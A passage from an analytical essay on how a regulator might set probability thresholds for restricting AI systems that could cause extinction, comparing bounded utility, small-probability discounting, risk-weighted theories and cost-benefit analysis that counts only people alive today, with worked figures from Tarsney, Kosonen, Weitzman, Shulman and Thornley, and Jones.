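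Tarsney also describes a variant called compact expected utility, or Compact EU, in which value can reach its ceiling. For example, every outcome at least as good as a trillion people living long, happy lives might have exactly the same utility. Under the formula above, value only approaches the ceiling, so one more happy life is always a slight improvement. Compact EU can satisfy the general form of anti-fanaticism without circular preferences, because no long shot can be better than a sure improvement large enough to lift every possible outcome to the maximum.

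With a ceiling on value, improvements beyond the maximum count for nothing. Someone certain that the world would stay above the maximum would have no reason, under this rule, to save a drowning child. Tarsney finds the view quite implausible, and it works especially badly for setting capability thresholds. If humanity's survival would put the world well above the maximum, a mistaken restriction that kills a million people counts as no loss. The break-even probability is then zero, so the regulator must restrict any system with any chance of causing extinction. Saving a million lives is a sure improvement, but it is far too small to lift an extinct world to the maximum, so the guarantee against long shots never applies.

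### Value in distant times and places

A ceiling on the value of the whole outcome faces the earlier objection about ancient Egypt and distant galaxies. If remote galaxies once contained enough happiness, transforming the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could count as trivial, which Beckstead and Thomas find implausible.

The exponential formula avoids the simplest version of the problem. Adding W distant lives to every outcome multiplies every difference in utility by the same factor, e^(−W/B), so the ranking of the options stays the same. Other bounded functions generally lack this property, and even the exponential one has problems when W is uncertain.

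Kosonen describes a choice between helping very many people if humanity's past was great and helping a few people if it was mediocre. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a trillion happy people have already lived somewhere in the universe, and a 1% chance that none have. One programme would save a million lives in the first case only, and the other would save 10,000 in the second case only. With B at 10^11, the first programme is worth about 45 lives and the second about 100. Under the ceiling, the regulator should therefore fund the second programme, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. Someone who adopted a ceiling to avoid betting on long shots might reasonably object to this result.

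For thresholds, this problem arises only if the regulator applies the ceiling to the whole universe. A regulator could instead count only the people its decisions might affect, and most would. That is sensible administration, but it gives up the idea that the ceiling describes how good the world is.

### A floor under harms

Extinction is bad partly because it prevents good lives, and a ceiling on goods limits that part of the loss. It doesn't limit harms such as suffering, so the stakes can still be astronomical in other scenarios. Suppose the regulator caps the value of happy lives at 10^11 but counts every miserable life in full. If a misused AI system could lead to 10^20 miserable lives, each as bad as a happy life is good, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 10^14.

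Bounded utility in Kosonen's sense therefore has a lower limit as well as an upper one. The lower limit is harder to defend, and Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of it because additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. If the floor has the same shape as the ceiling, then under the formula a 63% chance of 10^30 miserable lives is slightly less bad than 10^11 miserable lives for certain. In another of Kosonen's cases, many unhappy lives will exist if a coin lands heads. One option makes those lives far more numerous, but gives a lollipop to two people instead of one if the coin lands tails. When the heads outcome is already near the floor, bounded utility can favour this option because of the extra lollipop.

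A regulator has three choices about harms, and each has a drawback. Without a floor, the most horrible scenarios imaginable set the threshold. A floor near −10^11 makes the regulator almost indifferent to how much further a catastrophe spreads once it is big enough. A much lower floor is easier to accept morally but leaves the threshold nearly as strict as before.

### The same dispute about climate change

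Economists have argued over a similar limit in climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much people should give up now to protect against very severe warming. By his own "extremely crude" estimate, a doubling of greenhouse gases gave about a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C.

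His argument became known as the dismal theorem. An extra unit of consumption matters more to people the poorer they are, and in many economic models its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the possible damage followed a bell curve and economists knew exactly how wide the curve was, the worst cases would be so improbable that the expected value of that extra unit would stay finite. But economists have to estimate the width from limited observations, so they must average over many possible widths. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, meaning the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

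Suppose, for instance, that the tail follows a power law with an exponent of ten, and that an extra unit of consumption matters twice as much to someone half as rich. If consumption falls by a factor of e^100 instead of e^50, the probability drops by a factor of about 1,000, but the value of an extra unit rises by a factor of more than 10^21. The total therefore keeps growing as worse cases are included. In the model, no finite amount of present consumption is too much to give up for one guaranteed unit in the future. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data removes the problem.

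Weitzman avoided the conclusion that people should spend everything on preventing climate change by adding a bound that makes the answer finite. He modelled it on the value of a statistical life, which is the total that people will pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. His version concerns the risk of losing civilisation or the natural world as we know them. The result depends critically on this number, which comes from outside the model and which he says is presumably very big. It has the same role in his analysis as B has in a threshold.

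In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) reports and answers several objections from William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics who favoured tightening emissions limits gradually. Nordhaus argued that the usual utility function can produce extreme results, so the infinity might come from the function and not from the climate. Weitzman replied that Nordhaus used the same function in his own models. Nordhaus also questioned how Weitzman had combined 22 studies of the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Weitzman thought a different method might reduce the estimated chance of extreme warming from 5% to 2%, which he still found disturbing.

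Nordhaus's most practical objection was that governments could learn as they went and change course if the climate turned out to be unusually sensitive. Weitzman doubted that they could do so in time, since roughly 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after 100 years and 20% after 1,000. Nordhaus's objection applies only partly to AI. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers when trouble appears, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or reverse an extinction.

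Weitzman accepted that economists could easily remove the infinity by changing the utility function, cutting off the tail or adding a bound. But he argued that the answer then depends on details of the cut that nobody can justify with much confidence. He gave an example from the ordinary part of the models, where Nordhaus assumed that warming reduces welfare by a percentage of output. If warming instead subtracts from welfare separately, much stricter emissions limits follow, even without any uncertainty about the climate. Weitzman advised publishing results under many different assumptions and respecting the conclusions that hold under all of them.

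An AI regulator can follow that advice. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction exceeds the threshold in every row of the first table. One with a 1 in 50,000 chance exceeds it in only some rows, so the result depends on the choice of B.

### Choosing the ceiling

Orthodox decision theory supports having some ceiling because, as Kosonen notes, the standard axioms behind expected utility require utilities to be bounded. But a ceiling of 10^11 satisfies those axioms no better than one of 10^45. Setting B at 100 billion because about that many people have lived so far would imply that the future could never be worth more than the past, and it is hard to see why that would be true.

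Another approach is to infer the ceiling, B, from people's choices. If a person would refuse to let a million people die to remove a one-in-a-million risk of any loss, however large, their B must be below 10^12. If they would also refuse to let 1,000 people die to remove the same risk, it must be below 10^9. But with B at 10^9, the deaths of all eight billion people alive count as only about a billion deaths. Few people would accept that, so at least one of their choices has to change, and the formula doesn't determine which.

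Working backwards also means deciding which risks are worth acting on before choosing B, so the ceiling can't be an independent reason for the threshold. It can still help a regulator treat different cases consistently. With B at 10^11, a restriction that would cause a million deaths if mistaken is justified only if the danger has a probability of at least 1 in 100,000. For a restriction that would cause 1,000 deaths, the minimum is 1 in 100 million. A precaution that would do little harm if mistaken can therefore be worthwhile at probabilities too low to justify a ban.

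The ceiling is a judgement about value, and reasonable people will disagree about it. A strong longtermist will object that B = 10^11 treats the loss of 10^16 future lives as only 13 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. The developer of the system with a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing extinction will object that this B is too high, because the regulator would release the system if it counted only living people or set B at 10^10, but would restrict it with B at 10^11 and a vast future at stake. A parliament could settle on a value of B after a public debate, which would satisfy those who think legitimacy depends on a fair procedure. Under Rawls's stricter test, the developer is still entitled to a reason for that number, and the only reason for tightening the threshold from 1 in 7,700 to 1 in 100,000 is the value placed on people who have not been born.

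## Does ignoring very small probabilities solve the problem?

A ceiling on value limits how much a catastrophe can count. Another remedy, small-probability discounting, leaves the loss at its full size but treats any probability below some cut-off as zero when making decisions. If a regulator sets the cut-off at one in a million, an untestable story with a probability of one in a trillion has no weight, however many people might one day settle the Milky Way.

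The idea of ignoring very small probabilities is about three centuries old. Tarsney traces it to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who wanted a sensible price for a coin-flipping lottery with an infinite expected value. Jean d'Alembert later argued that a very long run of tails is metaphysically possible but physically impossible. The naturalist Buffon set the cut-off at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which is a risk that reasonable people ignore. Kosonen recounts that Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37, because nobody would worry about it. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is close to the chance of getting tails 50 times in a row, a chance he treats as zero.

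The table applies these cut-offs to the break-even probabilities from earlier, with a mistaken restriction still costing one million lives.

| Cut-off | Only the 8 billion people alive are lost | 10^16 future lives | 10^24 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10^18 |
| Monton | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| Condorcet | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 144,768 | 1 in 144,768 |
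| Buffon | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

With Buffon's cut-off, a regulator who counts future people is barely stricter than one who doesn't. Monton's cut-off makes a difference only if the future holds more than about 2 × 10^21 lives.

Monton thinks people may choose their own cut-off within reason. That may suit someone deciding whether to buy a lottery ticket, but a regulator chooses for everybody, and developers will prefer Buffon's number to Monton's. Any fixed cut-off also makes small differences in probability matter too much. If the cut-off is 1 in a million and the possible loss has no limit, a danger of 1.1 in a million can justify any sacrifice, while a danger of 0.9 in a million justifies none. Kosonen suggests a vague cut-off would reduce this problem somewhat.

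The philosopher Nicholas Smith made the weaker claim in 2014 that rationality permits people to ignore very small probabilities but doesn't require them to. Like the permissivism Tarsney recommends, this view lets one regulator approve a system at a probability of one in 10 billion and a colleague restrict it, without either making a mistake.

### Splitting one danger into 10,000

The simplest way to ignore very small probabilities is to apply a cut-off to outcomes. The regulator drops every outcome whose probability is below the cut-off, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and then maximises expected value as usual.

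Suppose an analyst lists 10,000 separate routes by which a system could cause extinction. Each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and at most one of them can happen. The total danger is

10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/1,000.

That means eight million expected deaths among people now alive, far more than the million deaths a mistaken restriction would cause. But a regulator who ignores probabilities below 1 in a million would ignore every route on the list and release the system as if it were perfectly safe. If the analyst had sorted the routes into 100 families of 100, each family would have a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the regulator would count them all. A developer could therefore get a dangerous system approved by listing its risks in finer detail in the safety report.

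Risks can also be divided by time. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per year is about 1 in 88 million per hour, so whether it falls below a cut-off depends on the period used. Kosonen gives the example of dividing extinction by asteroid into a separate outcome for each hour of 4 January 2055.

Kosonen considers grouping outcomes by how good they are, so that two equally bad routes count as one outcome. This works if all 10,000 routes are exactly equally bad. But extinction on 16 February is slightly better than extinction on 15 February, because everyone lives another day. Strict grouping would therefore still leave thousands of separate outcomes, each with a probability below the cut-off.

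Ignoring unlikely outcomes can also lead someone to choose an option that is never better and sometimes worse. In the simplest case, a ticket with a tiny chance of $1 million is valued the same as no ticket. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties fixes that case, but Kosonen gives another in which it doesn't help. Suppose outcomes with a probability below 3% are ignored. Ticket A has a 50% chance of paying $10 and a 1% chance of paying $100. Ticket B is the same, except that with 1% probability it pays $100 where A pays $10. After dropping the $100 prizes and scaling up the remaining probabilities to total 100%, A is worth about $5.05 and B exactly $5. There is no tie to break, so the person chooses A, although B always pays at least as much.

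### Ignoring unlikely circumstances

A regulator might instead ignore unlikely states of the world, meaning the circumstances that determine how each option turns out. People often think about remote risks this way. In almost every state, the decision doesn't affect whether humanity survives, so the regulator ignores the rare state in which it does.

Splitting states causes trouble here too, because how someone divides them can depend on which options they compare. In an example from Kosonen, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the cut-off for ignoring a probability is 2%.

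- A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2, and otherwise nothing.
- B always pays $10.
- C pays $1,000 on a 1, and otherwise $1.

When the person compares A with B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a 2% probability, which is just large enough to count. A is worth $20 and beats B. B beats C, because C does better only on a 1, and the person ignores that possibility. When the person compares C with A, 1 and 2 are separate states, because the two tickets pay the same on a 1 and different amounts on a 2. Each state has a 1% probability, so the person ignores both and prefers C's $1 to A's nothing. They therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

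Kosonen also tries comparing every option with doing nothing, but then someone can again prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse.

### Cutting off the tails

Tail discounting avoids these problems. It means ranking an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small share of the total probability at each end. Because the cutoff applies to total probability, splitting an outcome into many less likely ones makes no difference. The 10,000 routes together make up the worst thousandth of the distribution, so a regulator who ignores the worst millionth still counts 99.9% of their combined probability.

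However, tail discounting does almost nothing to loosen strict thresholds. Suppose other causes already give humanity a 10% chance of extinction, and a new system would add one in 10 billion. If outcomes are ranked from worst to best, extinction occupies the worst tenth. Cutting off the worst millionth does not move the boundary between extinction and survival, so the extra one in 10 billion counts in full. As Tarsney points out, someone who discounts tails is just as fanatical as an ordinary expected-value maximiser when the risk of extinction is already substantial. They would ignore the risk added by the system only if the world were otherwise almost perfectly safe.

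Even a low risk of extinction may still count if we rank outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the ends of the ranking. Kosonen argues that the future could turn out worse than extinction, for example if it contained enormous suffering, and that this isn't very unlikely. Such futures would fill the bottom of the ranking and push extinction towards the middle.

Tarsney describes another version, quantile discounting, that does ignore the extra one in 10 billion. It compares two options percentile by percentile. If releasing the system saves a million lives whatever else happens, release gives a better result at every percentile except in a range one ten-billionth wide, where release means extinction and restriction means survival. The regulator ignores that range and releases the system. But quantile discounting produces circular preferences of the kind that led the regulator in the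 earlier example to approve 1,000 systems one by one, including the lethal one.

Another approach, knowledge-based discounting, uses no numerical cut-off. A person rules out whatever they know won't happen and maximises expected value over the rest. Pascal can then say that he knows the mugger is lying. But new evidence can remove this knowledge. Kosonen imagines someone who knows that they won't match all seven numbers in a lottery, but stops knowing it after matching five. A regulator who "knows" that a system is harmless could be in the same position after one alarming test.

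### Many systems, each just below the limit

Small risks also add up across decisions. Suppose developers release 1,000 systems a year, each with a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and the risks are independent. The total chance of extinction over ten years is about 0.9%, or roughly 72 million expected deaths among people now alive. A regulator that ignores probabilities below 1 in a million would count each of these risks as zero.

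If each restriction led to a million deaths, someone who counts only living people would be right to ignore the dangers, since each system threatens 7,200 lives in expectation. But the cut-off gives the wrong answer when precautions do little harm. A safeguard might remove the danger but lead to 100 deaths per system. The regulator would reject it for all 10,000 systems, even though using it would lead to a million deaths over the decade and prevent about 72 million in expectation.

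The problem is just as bad when different people make the decisions. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. One of the systems will probably succeed if they all fire, but if every operator ignores tiny probabilities, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

The natural reply is to consider what everyone can achieve together. Smith and Monton reply similarly for one person who makes many similar choices. Kosonen calls the wider version collective difference-making and notes that someone must decide who belongs to the group. An AI regulator could group its decisions with those of its successors, foreign regulators or both, and if the group is large enough, almost no probability will be small enough to ignore. The regulator's choice would also depend on decisions in distant places that it can't influence.

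Pooling helps only if the risks are at least partly independent. If a million people all face the same mugger, he either has magic powers or he doesn't, so the chance that anyone gets a reward stays tiny. Likewise, if the only danger from all 10,000 systems comes from one possible flaw they share, the total danger stays at about 0.9 in a million. A regulator who applies a cut-off therefore needs to know how closely the systems' failures are linked, which is harder to estimate than the danger from any one of them.

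### Paying to give up an escape

Kosonen regards one money pump as an especially hard problem for discounting. A money pump is a series of choices in which someone pays for what they could have kept for free. In an example with a 2% cut-off, a person holds a ticket that has a 98% chance of paying $1. In the other 2% of cases, a coin toss decides whether they win $1 or lose $1 million.

1. A dealer offers to swap the ticket for an identical one, for a fee of half a cent. If the person accepts, they get no further offers.
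2. If they refuse and the 2% case comes up, the dealer will offer to cancel the coin toss for free, so that they win and lose nothing.

The person knows they would accept the second offer, because nobody sensible would risk $1 million on a coin toss to win $1. Refusing the first offer therefore gives them a 98% chance of $1 and otherwise nothing. Accepting it costs them the fee and gives them a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. They ignore the loss because 1% is below the cut-off, so they accept. They end up with the ticket they started with, but they have paid half a cent and lost their free way out of the coin toss.

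An agency that ignored very small probabilities might give up its power to recall an AI system. Before release, the combined chance of a warning sign and a disaster could be below the agency's cut-off, so it would see only drawbacks to keeping the power. If the warning sign then appeared, the chance of disaster could rise above the cut-off, and the agency would badly want the power back.

The person could avoid the fee by resolving in advance to refuse both offers. But then they have to go through with the coin toss if the 2% case comes up. Kosonen finds this untenable because the example works however large the loss is.

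Fanatics are vulnerable to money pumps too. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes one in which a person pays $50 to avoid a later trade they know they would accept. The trap for discounters is closer to choices a regulator might face, because it requires only a coin and a 2% chance, while the pump for fanatics requires a lottery with infinitely many possible prizes.

### Does the far future still matter?

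Kosonen argues that ignoring very small probabilities doesn't undermine the claim that the far future should dominate today's most important choices. On most estimates, the risk of extinction this century isn't small enough to ignore, and the case for that claim doesn't depend on space settlement or digital minds.

The main example is a donor with $10,000, who can save about 2.5 lives by paying for bednets. Kosonen assumes at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe within 100 years and supposes that $1 billion of safety work would cut that risk by 1%. The donor's share lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 10 billion. This saves more lives in expectation than the bednets if more than 25 billion people are expected to live in the far future. With a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, humanity needs an expected lifespan of only 265 years to meet that condition.

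A critic can still object that one in 10 billion is small enough to ignore. Kosonen answers with a dilemma. If people should consider what they can achieve together, $1 billion buys a 1-in-100,000 reduction, which is harder to dismiss. If they shouldn't, discounting small probabilities leads to disasters like the asteroid one and is implausible anyway.

This argument is a good defence of spending money on safety, but it gives little support to the strictest thresholds. Adding 25 billion future people to the eight billion now alive gives a break-even probability of about 1 in 33,000. To justify a threshold of one in 10 billion, a regulator would still need to assume a future with around 10^16 lives and have a reason to act on very unlikely dangers.

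### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators in other industries use very small numbers as limits. Tarsney notes that writers on risk regulation call ignoring small risks "de minimis" and usually treat it as a rule of thumb for officials, not a principle of rationality. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers are already adapting methods from nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI, so it matters what the limits in those industries mean.

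Under the British nuclear limits described earlier, an operator whose plant poses a risk of death between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year must keep reducing it until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. Even below 1 in a million, regulators can expect an operator to take a reasonable precaution. They therefore don't treat the risk as zero, because then no precaution against it would be reasonable, however cheap. Inspectors use the lower figure to decide where to stop spending most of their time.

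American aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion per flight-hour, which they would have no reason to do if they treated one in a million as zero. They set the limit this low because small risks add up. They started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight-hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these to aircraft systems. They then divided the resulting 1 in 10 million among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures. An AI regulator could likewise limit total risk and give each system a share of it, which would prevent developers from splitting a danger into parts small enough to ignore.

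Some people will still die under these limits. If a fleet flies 50 million hours a year, a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour will happen about once every 20 years. Society tolerates that because flying is useful and making planes even safer would be expensive.

The British figures can't simply carry over to extinction, because they describe the risk to one person. Suppose an AI system had a 1-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's risk would be at the edge of what British practice calls broadly acceptable, but the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. If a plant exposed 1,000 neighbours to the same individual risk, the expected toll would be one death every 1,000 years. Kosonen describes a smaller version, in which someone fires a gun into the air above a crowd. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably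 hit someone.

### Changing the attitude to risk

Instead of deleting small probabilities, a regulator could change how much weight risk has in the decision. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets people do this without ignoring anything. For a gamble with two outcomes, its value is

worst + r(p) × (best − worst),

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might square the probability, as in the earlier example, so that r(p) = p².

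Caution of this kind makes thresholds stricter, but squaring only halves the break-even probability. If a system has a probability d of causing extinction, humanity survives it with probability 1 − d, which squares to about 1 − 2d, so the danger counts double. A less cautious regulator who used the square root would count about half the danger, a trivial change when the disputed thresholds differ by a factor of more than a million. Loosening the threshold that much would take a function that is almost flat near certainty. That amounts to ignoring small dangers, which brings back the problem with many systems.

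The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that risk aversion can even make extinction look better than survival. The future might contain more misery than happiness, and a cautious person gives that possibility extra weight. Say the future has a 70% chance of being worth 100 and a 30% chance of being worth −100, while extinction is worth zero. The expected value of survival is 40. With r(p) = p², it is

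−100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2,

so extinction comes out slightly better. Anyone who thinks terrible futures are much less likely than 30% can avoid this result with the same function. But a regulator who adopts risk aversion in order to protect humanity has to check that it still favours protecting humanity.

Tarsney has proposed a more permissive standard, which *Tiny probabilities of great value* summarises. A choice is irrational only if another option stochastically dominates it, meaning that the other option has a better chance of reaching at least some level of value and no worse chance of reaching any other level. On its own, this standard rules out very little. Restricting a system makes the worst outcome less likely and releasing it makes the best outcome more likely, so neither option dominates.

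The picture changes once the regulator adds everything that the decision can't affect, such as how much happiness and suffering exists elsewhere in the universe. If this background is uncertain enough, the option with the higher expected value can come to dominate. Measure the background in happy lives, with suffering as a negative number, and suppose the chance that it differs from the middle estimate by more than x is e^(−x/s). A larger s means more uncertainty. If restriction costs a million lives almost for certain and extinction would cost 10^16, restriction dominates at or above these probabilities of danger:

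| Background uncertainty s, in lives | Lowest probability at which restriction dominates |
|---|---|
| 10^9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10^12 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10^14 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10^16 | 1 in 6.3 billion |

At somewhat lower probabilities, the regulator may choose either option. This is attractive because it lets people turn down remote gambles while still requiring them to act on more substantial risks. But when the uncertainty is large enough, stochastic dominance is almost as strict as expected value. To know which row applies, an AI regulator would have to estimate how uncertain we are about the amount of happiness in other galaxies.

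## What follows if only people alive today are counted?

Shulman and Thornley count only people alive today. Unlike proposals to cap value or ignore probabilities below a cut-off, their approach doesn't change how a regulator reasons. They argue that if the American government assessed catastrophe prevention with the cost-benefit analysis it already applies to road safety and pollution, it should spend far more on prevention than it does now.

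### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

A government that saw the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have reason to keep spending to prevent it long after most voters wanted to stop. Shulman and Thornley imagine it paying researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that add only a tiny risk, and building self-sufficient colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents could never leave. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. It might also regulate new technology so cautiously that people alive today missed cures for their diseases. Shulman and Thornley conclude that no democracy could adopt such a policy and keep it, because voters would abandon a government that tried.

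Toby Ord, whose risk estimates they use, disagrees. He thinks many people have reason to dread extinction even without counting future lives, because they don't want to belong to the generation that breaks a chain of 10,000. He adds that someone can value all people equally, whenever they live, and still want limits on the sacrifices a government may force on anyone. He suggests that the world might eventually spend 1% of its income on protecting its future.

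This is a fair defence of longtermists, few of whom want underground colonies. But a government also has to know how much safety each billion dollars should buy. It can't work that out from loyalty to past generations, and a limit on sacrifice only sets a maximum for spending.

### The cost-benefit calculation

Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% risk per century, or 1.85% per decade, of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least five billion people. Since fewer than nine billion people are alive, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in it. The average American therefore has about a 1% risk of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly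 ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a package of measures that includes vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To put a price on this, they set the value of a statistical life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range. At that value, 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000.

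| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of this that goes to Americans alive today (about 80%) | $517 billion |

Even the last figure is above $400 billion, so the package passes without any help from future generations or foreigners.

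The result depends most on the assumption that the package cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend that figure by imagining a large set of worlds that fit our present evidence and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That judgment is an intuition, but the package has some room for error. Using the $646 billion figure, it breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points, or a thirtieth of the total risk they estimate. If the risk for the decade were only 0.1%, however, the package would have to remove more than 60% of it to break even.

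Their other inputs are cautious. They use the highest official discount rate and assume that all the benefits arrive at the end of the decade. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

Someone who distrusts every forecast of unprecedented disasters can still accept the package's pandemic measures. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. The same argument can't be made for AI, which has caused no comparable disaster.

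### A threshold in dollars

Shulman and Thornley apply their method to spending, but it can also set a capability threshold. As an illustration, suppose that designating a system as dangerous costs the United States $10 billion, and that missing a dangerous one kills five-ninths of 330 million people, or about 183 million. At $7 million a life, the loss is about $1.28 quadrillion. The break-even probability is then

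$10 billion / ($1.28 quadrillion + $10 billion),

or about 1 in 130,000.

This is much stricter than the 1 in 8,000 in the earlier examples, even though it counts fewer deaths, because the restriction does less harm. At $7 million a life, $10 billion equals about 1,400 deaths instead of a million. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in 130,000 |
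| A life is worth $11.8 million | 1 in 220,000 |
| Designation costs $1 trillion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Designation removes only a tenth of the danger | 1 in 13,000 |
| Five billion deaths worldwide count equally | 1 in 3.5 million |
| The loss is 10^16 future lives at $7 million each | 1 in 7 trillion |

Counting foreigners makes the threshold about 27 times as strict, and also counting future people makes it another two million times as strict. A regulator who leaves out future people can still act on a risk that most people would call remote, if the restriction costs little.

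### Do these values hold for a catastrophe?

The loss in the example is about 45 times what the United States produces in a year, and nobody could pay that. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from much smaller choices, such as the extra wages people demand for risky jobs or the price they pay for a smoke alarm. Their studies often concern changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000.

That isn't a serious problem near the threshold. If a system has a 1 in 130,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, each American's risk of dying is about 1 in 230,000, and each American's share of the $10 billion is about $30. People make such choices all the time. Shulman and Thornley's package is larger but still affordable, at about $1,200 per person for a risk reduction of 5.5 in 10,000.

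Multiplying the value of a life by the risk of death becomes less reliable when the risk is larger. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, while annual output per American is about $85,000. People could spread the payment over years, since it buys decades of life. But each extra dollar they give up hurts more than the last.

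Jones, an economist at Stanford, builds this into a model. In the main version, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time if nobody spends anything on prevention. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and one full year's output would remove half of the removable part. People who care only about themselves should spend 15.8% of output a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. By comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of output during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

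The best amount to spend varies a great deal with the inputs. When Jones drew them at random ten million times, it averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero. This happens when the risk is low or spending does little to reduce it. In the main version, for example, the best amount falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

Adding one future generation the same size as the present one raises recommended spending in the main version from 15.8% to 29.5% of output, and the average from 8.1% to 18.4%. With 10^16 future lives in the same equation, at the value Jones gives each future life, recommended spending is about 99% of output. These results make Shulman and Thornley's worry about overshooting hard to dismiss.

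Wage studies may also understate how much people value avoiding death in a catastrophe. A roofer who takes a dangerous job for higher pay expects his children and his country to carry on if he dies. Many people would presumably pay more to avoid a death that also took everyone they loved. Shulman and Thornley suggest placing a higher value on preventing deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic because these are worse ways to die. American and British officials have recommended the same for cancer deaths.

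### What citizens will pay for future people

Some citizens care whether humanity has a future, and a cost-benefit analysis can include what they would pay for it. Shulman and Thornley call this altruistic willingness to pay. The US Department of Justice provided a precedent when, in assessing a rule on disabled access, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

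If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could justifiably spend $1.65 billion a year on doing so. The money would mainly go to projects that do little for people now alive. Shulman and Thornley's chief example is a refuge from which a small group of survivors could rebuild civilisation.

One objection is that people who care about others also care about what those others have to pay, so the two concerns cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for our refuges. Another objection is that people who want refuges can give to a charity. But many would contribute only if everyone else did, and a government can arrange that through taxes.

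Suppose Americans would each pay $5, purely for the sake of future people, to remove a 0.1% risk of extinction. That implies a value of $1.65 trillion for humanity's future, which would add about a tenth of a percent to the $1.28 quadrillion loss in the earlier example and hardly affect a capability threshold. To double the loss, they would have to be willing to pay nearly $3,900 each.

A longtermist will object that the importance of future people can't depend on what present people are willing to give up for them. Shulman and Thornley answer that a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one, because the best measures already pass the cost-benefit test and further measures achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen begins to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total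 risk of 1%. If safer research halves the first chance and early detection halves the second, either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

A policy that reduces risk "almost as much" may still leave out a lot. If the future holds 10^16 lives, reducing the risk by another hundredth of a percentage point would save a trillion of them in expectation. The better reason for longtermists to accept the compromise is that voters would reject anything stricter. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to it openly, so that other citizens don't have to fear what they would do with more power.

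### Moral reasons to give possible people less weight

Person-affecting views are a moral basis for leaving out people who don't exist. Cost-benefit analysis also leaves them out, but because they can't pay for anything, which is not much of a moral reason. On the simplest person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who are never born are not worse off, so on this view extinction is bad only for the eight billion people it kills.

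This view has trouble with policies that change who is born. Suppose a lax threshold allows a dictator to use AI to take permanent control, and people two centuries later live poor but worthwhile lives under the regime. With a stricter threshold, different couples would have met and different people would have been born. The lax threshold therefore made none of the people living under the regime worse off, and on this view it did nothing wrong to them. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous.

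The simple view also makes it hard to explain why it would be wrong to create a child who will only suffer. If a child who is never born loses nothing by missing a happy life, it also gains nothing by avoiding a miserable one. A defender can say that misery counts against creating someone while happiness doesn't count in favour, but then has to justify the difference.

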